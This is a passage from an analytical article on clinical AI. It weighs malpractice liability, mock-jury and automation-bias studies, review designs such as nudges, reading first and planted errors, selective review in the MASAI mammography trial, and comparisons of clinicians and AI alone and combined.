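Price concludes that the idea of physicians having final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". This is hard to dispute for faults that only show up across many patients. It is less convincing for errors that depend on what the patient said or what the doctor felt during an examination, because the developer can't check those.

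### What mock jurors decided

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how an AI's opinion affects the blame a radiologist receives. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people took part. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The others read about a missed lung cancer that killed the patient. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case, and only the information about the AI changed.

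The figures show the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found nothing, and participants saw how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants saw how often its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

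A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had caught was about 17 percentage points more likely to lose the case than one without AI. Some of this extra blame is reasonable, because the bleed was detectable and the radiologist had been warned about it.

The effect of the error rate is harder to defend. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), participants in the brain bleed case were more lenient if they had learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. But the other half of the flagged patients were bleeding, which is a strong reason to look again. Participants may have taken "half" to mean that the AI was guessing. In the lung cancer case, disclosing the error rate lowered blame by less than six points, which could be due to chance, so lawyers can't count on disclosure to protect a radiologist.

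In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of a study that appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues then varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The 282 participants judged another case in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed, this time one that the AI had flagged in both versions. About 75% sided against the radiologist who read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. If the two groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

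The second reading made no difference to the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants gave the radiologist credit for effort, which fits a legal standard of reasonable care. But hospitals may take a less helpful lesson and record a first reading mainly for its value in court. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* notes that practices would have to weigh the extra reading against the time AI is supposed to save. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

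Advice about treatment may work differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. In each, the AI recommended standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the physician's liability. Rejecting advice to give unusual care, and giving standard care instead, did not offer similar protection, contrary to Price's table and the expectations of legal scholars.

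### From mock verdicts to real claims

Participants in the study by Bernstein and colleagues read a short description and chose a side. Unlike jurors, they didn't deliberate or hear from expert witnesses, or from a defense lawyer who could explain how many flags the radiologist had correctly dismissed that month. The study also described only cases in which the radiologist was wrong and the patient suffered a severe injury, so the results can't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who followed a false flag and sent a healthy patient for a needless biopsy.

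Real jurors seem to side with doctors far more often than mock jurors do. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2012) studied closed malpractice claims against American physicians and found that fewer than one in 20 of those that reached litigation ended in a trial verdict. Physicians won about 80% of those verdicts, whereas in the mock trials physicians lost more than half the time even without AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because insurers tend to settle strong claims, which may leave weaker ones to reach trial. The mock studies are more useful for estimating the difference between conditions than a physician's chance of losing. Even this difference could shrink once both sides have called experts.

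Jurors' opinions affect even cases that settle before trial, because lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do. An AI flag in the record could therefore raise the settlement amount.

Actual claims offer little evidence so far. Anderson told KevinMD in June 2026 that he had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, though his company is well placed to notice them. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched hundreds of American tort cases involving software for a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but had to rely largely on disputes over conventional software. The suits against Cigna and UnitedHealth concern denied insurance coverage, so they are weak evidence of who is blamed when a doctor signs a wrong note or dismisses a correct flag.

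The small number of claims doesn't show that AI rarely causes harm. Malpractice cases take years to resolve, and hospitals adopted many of these tools only recently. A patient who receives a bad diagnosis may also never learn that software suggested it. Insurers could help by recording in every claim whether an AI tool was involved, what it recommended and whether the clinician agreed. Those records would show whether clinicians who override an AI lose more often or pay larger settlements than those who follow one.

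### When rejecting the AI is the riskier choice

Suppose a radiologist dismisses 900 AI flags in a year and is right about 891 of them (the numbers are invented). Those 891 patients avoid unnecessary scans or biopsies without knowing it. The other nine have a missed abnormality and a record showing that the AI flagged it. The radiologist faces extra blame for those nine misses and gets no legal credit for the correct dismissals. Ordering a follow-up for all 900 would be tedious and expensive but safer for the radiologist.

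Following up an AI finding that the doctor doubts might be right for suspected brain bleeds, where a miss can be catastrophic and a second look takes little effort. It makes less sense for thyroid nodules, many of which are harmless, yet the endocrinologist in Toro-Tobon's example had to decide whether to follow one up. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. In the aneurysm experiment, two of nine radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a finding they doubted.

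This pressure mostly discourages signers from overriding the AI when it raises an alarm or recommends a test. It gives them a reason to agree even after a careful review has convinced them that the AI is wrong. By contrast, a radiologist who reports a tumor on a scan the AI cleared takes little legal risk. A doctor also has no legal reason to leave a wrong medicine in a drafted note, and may be liable for doing so. Legal fear therefore can't explain why physicians send faulty message drafts unchanged. Time pressure and misplaced trust are better explanations.

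An earlier experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2023) suggests roughly how strong this effect is. Six radiologists judged whether 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan. They read the images first without AI and later with results that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. In some sessions the researchers told them that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that they would not.

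For the eight X-rays that the AI wrongly flagged, radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time without AI. This rose to 80.5% when they thought the AI's result would not stay on file and to 86.0% when they thought it would. The 5.5-point difference suggests that a permanent record discourages radiologists from disagreeing with the AI, but the false flag itself added 29.1 points. Removing the legal risk would therefore probably leave most of the deference to AI in place. However, the study had only six radiologists, and keeping a result on file is a mild threat compared with a lawsuit.

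### Does responsibility make reviewers more careful?

Defenders of clinician liability can reply, with good experimental support, that people check more carefully when they have to answer for a mistake. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave an instruction that contradicted the students' instruments.

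The researchers told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Students accountable only for other parts of the task, such as response time, did not show this benefit. A hospital that holds doctors legally responsible for accuracy but praises them for clearing their message queues encourages both accuracy and speed, but doctors are reminded of speed every day.

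The results were weaker among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. Either way, professionals who already take the job seriously may not respond much to being told they are accountable.

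Clinicians resemble the pilots more than the students because they were already responsible for what they signed before AI arrived. In the pilot study of AI-drafted reports for chronic disease, that responsibility led them to verify everything. The Sydney nurses were also accountable for their double checks, but did only 1% of the required ones independently. A clinical version of the Skitka experiment would randomly assign some clinicians to explain a sample of their sign-offs to a colleague, then count how many planted errors each group caught and how many correct outputs it wrongly changed. The second count matters because clinicians who fear blame may also change correct outputs.

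Malpractice liability also differs from the accountability the students faced. They knew that they would have to explain themselves that day, whereas a lawsuit is unlikely, comes years later and usually follows only if the patient was badly hurt. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people must explain their decision process to an audience whose views they don't know. When they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to conform.

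A radiologist who has read about the mock juries has some idea of what jurors think. If jurors are likely to side with an AI flag that proves correct, fear of a jury will encourage the radiologist to agree with flags. Asking a respected colleague to review a few decisions a month, including correct ones, would be closer to the conditions that worked in the laboratory.

### The AMA's proposal to share liability

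In 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors, noting that fear of liability made doctors hesitant to adopt the tools. In autumn 2026, it published an issue brief that gave physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA reasoned that doctors have little control over how others develop and deploy these tools, so they shouldn't be expected to protect patients from the tools' faults. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

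In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. According to the AMA, a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result. In the AMA's example, an AI product makes a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check what information it used.

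This would put more of the cost on the organizations that can fix such faults. It would also stop employers from requiring a doctor to use a tool and then leaving the doctor to answer for its mistakes.

However, the AMA also insists that physicians are indispensable. In August 2026, it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society stating that humans must stay in the loop and can't be replaced, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). It is awkward to argue that only a physician's judgment can keep patients safe and also that physicians shouldn't be liable when that judgment fails. The two positions are compatible only if physicians remain liable for errors they could reasonably have caught. Nonalgorithmic describes a Utah draft bill from November 2026 that takes roughly this approach.

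Hospitals and device makers would each prefer someone else to do the extra work of oversight. Hospitals generally support requiring developers and vendors to monitor how well their systems perform, since flaws in opaque systems can be hard for hospitals to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both were discussing oversight rather than replying to the AMA's liability plan.

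Patients could lose out if lawmakers adopted only the part of the plan that protects doctors. Today, someone injured by an AI error that a doctor signed off on can at least bring a familiar kind of claim against an insured professional. If a new law blocked that claim, the patient would have to prove that the software was defective, against a company with better evidence and license terms in its favor. Compulsory insurance would help ensure there was money to collect but wouldn't make the defect easier to prove.

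The words "as intended" could also make the protection much narrower than it sounds. Vendors of sign-off products intend a clinician to review every output, and they usually state this in their instructions. After an injury, a vendor could argue that a doctor who missed the error had not reviewed the output properly and so had not used the product as intended. The doctor would then have to prove in court that the review was careful, with little evidence except the signature.

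## Trials of better review

If clinicians knew which AI outputs were likely to be wrong, they could carefully check only those. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested a version of this idea. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained errors.

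One group saw only the advice. The other also saw two "nudges": a reminder about the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of how far to trust the advice on that case. The researchers drew the rating from three other AI models. According to Syfrah, which reproduces the trial's registration, the trial aimed to reduce physicians' "uncritical acceptance" of wrong recommendations.

Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 points higher on average. If the nudges had no effect when the advice was sound, they raised scores on the three faulty cases by about 15 points. The gain on those cases was larger if the nudges also led some physicians to reject sound advice, but then they did some harm that the average doesn't show. In the team's 2025 experiment, errors in half of the cases lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points, so the nudges may recover about half of that loss, though the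 two trials used different AI models. Physicians saw the reminder and the rating together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

Half of the advice was faulty, which makes the gain look bigger than it would be in a clinic. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a 15-point gain on faulty cases alone would raise the average score by less than one point.

### When the traffic light is wrong

A green light on wrong advice could be worse than no light, because the physician has to disagree with several sources that seem to agree with each other. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, most physicians who had the right answer gave it up when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer.

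How often this happens depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If three models each miss an error 20% of the time, all three miss it less than 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if they always fail together. Planted errors probably make the rating look better than it is, because the other models have no particular reason to share a mistake that a researcher wrote, whereas a missing discharge letter would mislead all of them.

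A red light on a correct output takes time to check and can lead the clinician to replace it with a wrong one. Suppose a tool is wrong five times in 1,000, and the rating turns red for four of those five errors and for 5% of the correct outputs. A clinician would see about 54 red lights, only four of them justified. Prescribers learned to click past drug alerts that were justified about as rarely.

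### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A simpler remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional reading first and could revise it after seeing the AI's results.

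When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag immediately agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had read the image first. Reading first reduced agreement with wrong flags, but also with correct ones. Average time per image was almost the same in the two groups, at 189 and 191 seconds, but individual radiologists varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

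*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found a similar trade-off in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others got one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it.

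The table shows the share of correct answers. The X-ray figures cover findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, and the meal figures for correct advice are calculated from the published averages.

| Task and design | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays, AI shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Dog X-rays, own reading first | 94% | 66% |
| Meals, AI shown at once | about 72% | 8% |
| Meals, cognitive forcing | about 67% | 27% |

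Taken at face value, the results imply that reading first improves accuracy on the X-rays only if the AI is wrong on more than about a third of findings, and that forcing helps with the meals only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. These thresholds are rough because several of the differences could be due to chance. They explain why forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the meal experiment, even though people resisted wrong advice much better. People who had no AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong, with 49% accuracy.

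Recording an answer first can also leave the AI with little influence on the final answer. The veterinary radiologists who read first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than the radiologists who saw its answers at once. The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists accepted 67% of the AI's flags when they saw them at once and 65% when they read first, and they may already have been checking the images carefully for those findings.

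The mammography experiment that AuntMinnieEurope describes gives less reason to expect that reading the scan before seeing the AI's rating protects radiologists from its errors. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists. Readers followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and changed a correct reading to the wrong rating in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. A one-category error is small enough to look like a reasonable second opinion, which may be why these readers adopted wrong ratings so much more often than the veterinary radiologists. Highlighted images helped the readers, but these images always came in the last session, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

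A recorded diagnosis may not protect the treatment decision either. In the experiment with written breast cases, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that residents who had classified a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. A hospital that asks doctors to commit to a diagnosis beforehand should probably ask for a management plan too.

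When the AI's advice is good, seeing it early can be an advantage. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to get an AI's opinion before or after forming their own on written cases, and planted no errors in the AI's advice. Overall scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took 57 seconds less per case. The time difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed instructions.

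Everett and colleagues noticed another problem in the AI-second group, where physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A physician could therefore mistake a response influenced by their own answer for a second opinion. To keep the two opinions independent, the software has to withhold the physician's answer from the AI and the AI's answer from the physician.

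### Pauses and required reasons

Results from clinical tasks are less encouraging than those of the meal experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased those decisions, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias. The designs were least effective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people a hospital would most want to slow down.

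*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a randomized trial with written clinical cases and no AI, also failed to show a benefit. The tool seemed to improve participants' reasoning when researchers listened to them think aloud. Nobody was watching during the trial itself, and the researchers couldn't be sure how much participants had engaged with the tool. A hospital that adds a reflection screen to its sign-off button will have the same difficulty telling how much clinicians engage with it.

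*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians to judge the patient first, check systematically for contradictions, and call a "time-out" when the AI conflicts with their bedside findings. These are proposals, not trial results. A time-out triggered by a conflict doesn't interrupt routine cases, but the clinician has to notice the conflict first. That step fails when a draft says "stomach virus" and the doctor keeps reading without questioning it.

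Requiring written reasons has worked poorly for drug alerts, where entering "will monitor" became a quick way to dismiss them. The requirement also often applies to only one decision, as in the thyroid case, where reviewers must justify rejecting the AI's flag but not accepting it. Asking for a reason either way would remove that imbalance but require more typing.

Delays waste reviewers' time when errors are rare. A 30-second wait before each output would double the review time in the earlier example, and reviewers would spend most of the added time on correct outputs.

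### Confidence labels and links to sources

In *To Trust or to Think*, some participants also saw the AI's confidence level when it was low. Their overall performance did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the explanation. The Qazi trial's rating may be more useful because it came from models other than the one that wrote the advice, but nobody has compared the two kinds of label directly.

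In the dermatology experiment, physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's correct one 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they didn't. Overall, 37 of the 46 physicians improved and only one got worse. But the raters judged that only 60.6% of individual citations supported the answer they accompanied, so a busy reader who assumes a cited source supports the answer will often be wrong, even if the answer is correct.

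An exact quotation is quicker to check than a link to a long guideline. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether language models could back each claim in a clinical answer with a word-for-word quotation, and the best models did so for about 75% of claims. If the software clearly marked the remaining quarter, a reviewer could see which claims to look up.

*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. An AI scribe could meet that condition for some errors. For example, if a note wrongly listed a blood thinner, and that line linked to the moment in the recording where the patient said she had stopped taking it, the doctor could check the entry in seconds. An omitted symptom has no line in the note to link. A scribe could list the parts of the conversation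 it left out, but the doctor would have to read those too.

### Known errors and limits on volume

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping known errors into their ordinary work. Evans and colleagues showed that this is practical, at least for images, by hiding 100 mammograms among a hospital's normal cases. For AI drafts, the software would have to keep a planted error from reaching the patient if the clinician signed it, which is simple for a message and riskier for a prescription.

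Planting 50 errors would give a rough estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If they caught 30, the true rate would probably lie between 46% and 74%. Measuring how often reviewers spoil correct outputs takes far more work. For the improved tool in the earlier example, the break-even level was one spoiled output in every 500 correct ones. To be reasonably sure that reviewers spoil no more than that, a hospital would have to check 1,500 correct outputs and find none spoiled.

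Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. If a tool makes five errors in 1,000 outputs, adding 20 more raises the rate from one in 200 to about one in 40. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer targets when targets became rare again. The practice made people readier to report a target but no better at telling targets from distractors, so planted errors could also lead clinicians to change more correct drafts. The participants were volunteers searching images on a screen in a laboratory, so the study is weak evidence about doctors reading prose.

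Limits on volume have even less direct support. The main precedent is the daily cap on cervical slides. Lijo's formula gives a rough idea of a limit for AI drafts. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a reader needs about four and a half minutes per draft to catch 60% of errors, which allows roughly 105 drafts in an eight-hour day with no breaks. The same cap would waste most of the day if the reader could spot errors in half a minute.

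### Letting AI choose what people look at

In all of the designs so far, clinicians review every output, and the aim is to help them do it better. Selective review gives more human attention to the cases that AI rates as risky and less to the others. The best evidence for it comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

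In the AI group, software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. About 90% of examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

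*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, on cancers that appeared after a normal screening.

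| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They matter because they include the cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be aggressive. Screening's sensitivity is the share of the cancers in the table that it found.

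In the MASAI trial, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings and almost no additional false alarms. If each reading takes a minute, this saved about 800 hours of radiologists' time. In the final results, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the data don't establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

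Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in that group over the following two years. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared later. Others might never have harmed the women, and 23 of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. All 76 count as successes in the sensitivity figure, so it may overstate the benefit to patients.

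Other screening programs also had higher detection rates with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI while reading workload fell by a third, and that in a German study of 463,094 women the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomized. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI with two other prospective trials and reports a detection ratio of 1.13, but advises against using that figure because the trials addressed different questions.

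In the MASAI trial, radiologists read the mammogram itself, as they would have without the software, and decided for themselves whether to recall the woman, rather than signing an AI's report. The AI mostly determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. It also gathered the likeliest cancers into a small group of examinations, where radiologists had more reason to expect cancer, which should weaken the tendency to miss rare targets. Researchers followed the women for two years, so they could count the mistakes among examinations that radiologists had passed as normal. Hospitals that require a signature on every AI note usually have no such follow-up.

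The comparison was also with two radiologists. MASAI had no group in which AI worked without a human reader, so it shows that the second reading was often unnecessary but not how much the remaining one contributed. In a larger British trial, EDITH, at least one radiologist will also read every image, according to Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The trial started in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

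### Could selective review work for drafts?

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and clinicians have 500 minutes to review them. Each error takes five minutes to find on average, and clinicians introduce errors into 1% of the correct drafts they review. They could spend 30 seconds on every draft or five minutes on each of 100. The table applies Lijo's formula to invented numbers. In the middle column, software selects the 100 drafts, which include 40 of the 50 errors.

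| | All 1,000 drafts | 100 drafts, well chosen | 100 drafts, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among reviewed drafts | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 4.8 | 25.3 | 3.2 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Wrong after review | 54.7 | 25.3 | 47.8 |

Choosing well which drafts to review catches five times as many errors as briefly checking every draft in the same working time, and it puts fewer correct drafts at risk of unnecessary changes. Briefly checking every draft leaves more errors than no review at all. It would do much better if the errors were easy to spot.

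The middle column depends on software that can tell which drafts are likely to be wrong. Mammography programs can test that because cancers eventually become apparent. Errors in visit notes rarely come to light, so a hospital would have to pay someone to compare a random sample of the unselected drafts with recordings of the visits. If that sample contained nearly as many errors per draft as the selected group, the software's selection would be of little use to reviewers.

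## AI alone compared with AI plus a clinician

If an AI is more accurate than the clinician who signs off on its output, requiring sign-off could make care worse. Testing this requires comparing clinicians alone, AI alone, and clinicians with AI on the same cases. Many researchers leave out the AI-alone group. Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits for human–AI teams, but they defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a team can do better than clinicians alone while still doing worse than the AI alone.

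AI alone scored highest in most of the recent three-way comparisons in medicine. However, these trials mostly used written cases, and the clinicians usually gave their own answers with the AI's help. A clinician who signs a finished output starts from the AI's answer and must make an effort to change it, so they would probably make fewer changes, both helpful and harmful.

### Diagnosis

The best-known comparison, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

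Many of the physicians may never have seen the answers for which GPT-4 scored 92%. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model, but the physicians had to write their own, and 29 of the 50 used such chatbots less than once a month or never. The trial therefore tested the physicians' skill with a chatbot as well as their willingness to accept its advice.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by showing every doctor in the AI group the same prepared suggestion from GPT-5. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, worked on complex kidney cases, and an answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors in the AI group answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion.

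GPT-5 showed the right diagnosis in 178 cases where the doctor had started with a wrong answer. The doctors corrected their answers in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This is weak evidence that the doctors resisted bad advice, because the 69 seem to include every answer that started out correct, and GPT-5 was probably right in most of those cases too.

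If these doctors are treated as reviewers of GPT-5's answers, they ended up wrong in more than a third of the cases the model got right. At that rate, they would have lowered its accuracy even if they had corrected all of its errors.

The table also includes the trial by Everett and colleagues, who built a version of GPT-4 designed to work with physicians, and the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

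| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The rows aren't comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. In Everett's trial, the gap between physicians with AI and AI alone could be due to chance. The dermatology experiment used a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. GPT-5, with the same reference library, answered 93% of the larger set of questions correctly, so a stronger model would probably have widened the gap in the dermatology experiment.

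*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) made a similar comparison using real patients' voices. In the study, 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians in China judged what kind of throat disease a patient had before anyone looked with a scope. Their accuracy rose to 56.8% after they saw the AI's assessment but again stayed below the AI's own. When a clinician was right and the AI was wrong, the clinician switched to the AI's answer 23.5% of the time. When both were right, clinicians changed their answer only 5.1% of the time.

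These clinicians were not clearly more likely to adopt the AI's correct recommendations than its incorrect ones. This is more worrying for sign-off, because review works only if the reviewer can distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones at least some of the time.

### Treatment advice and imaging

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a project that has since expanded, tested advice about what to do for a patient. Its 100 cases were based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient.

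In April 2026, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of these cases. They worked without AI on two cases, with GPT-5.4 on two, and with any resource they liked on two. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians who used it still scored below the leading models alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the AI and left out many of its good recommendations.

Some of this gap may reflect how physicians write their plans. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, which could lower the scores of physicians who leave routine follow-up unstated. But the physicians and the AI had nearly identical instructions, and a nurse or patient reading the plan would also miss an unstated step.

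The large imaging trials provide less evidence about AI alone. In the Swedish MASAI trial, for example, a radiologist read every mammogram. A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of human–AI teams in health care. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes the review's finding that the teams did not outperform "medical AI alone". According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other, which is how sign-off usually works.

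### When the combination wins

The most useful evidence on when to add a human comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive value means the human-AI combination did better.

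| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of humans or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where humans were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than humans | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text or other content | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |

In more than 95% of these systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so they resemble sign-off fairly closely. AI with human oversight can make fewer errors than the AI or the human alone, but on average it did not, contrary to the claim in the narrative review by Olawade and colleagues.

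Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments in which people worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

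Comparing the combination with the better of the clinician or the AI alone is slightly unfair, because luck can inflate the better score. But this would count against the combination in every experiment, so it can't explain why combinations did better where humans outperformed the AI. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular clinic.

In an update covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) used AI agents to find and read the studies. Human-AI combinations again beat humans alone (g = +0.53) but did worse than the better of humans alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments because most researchers had not tested AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this.

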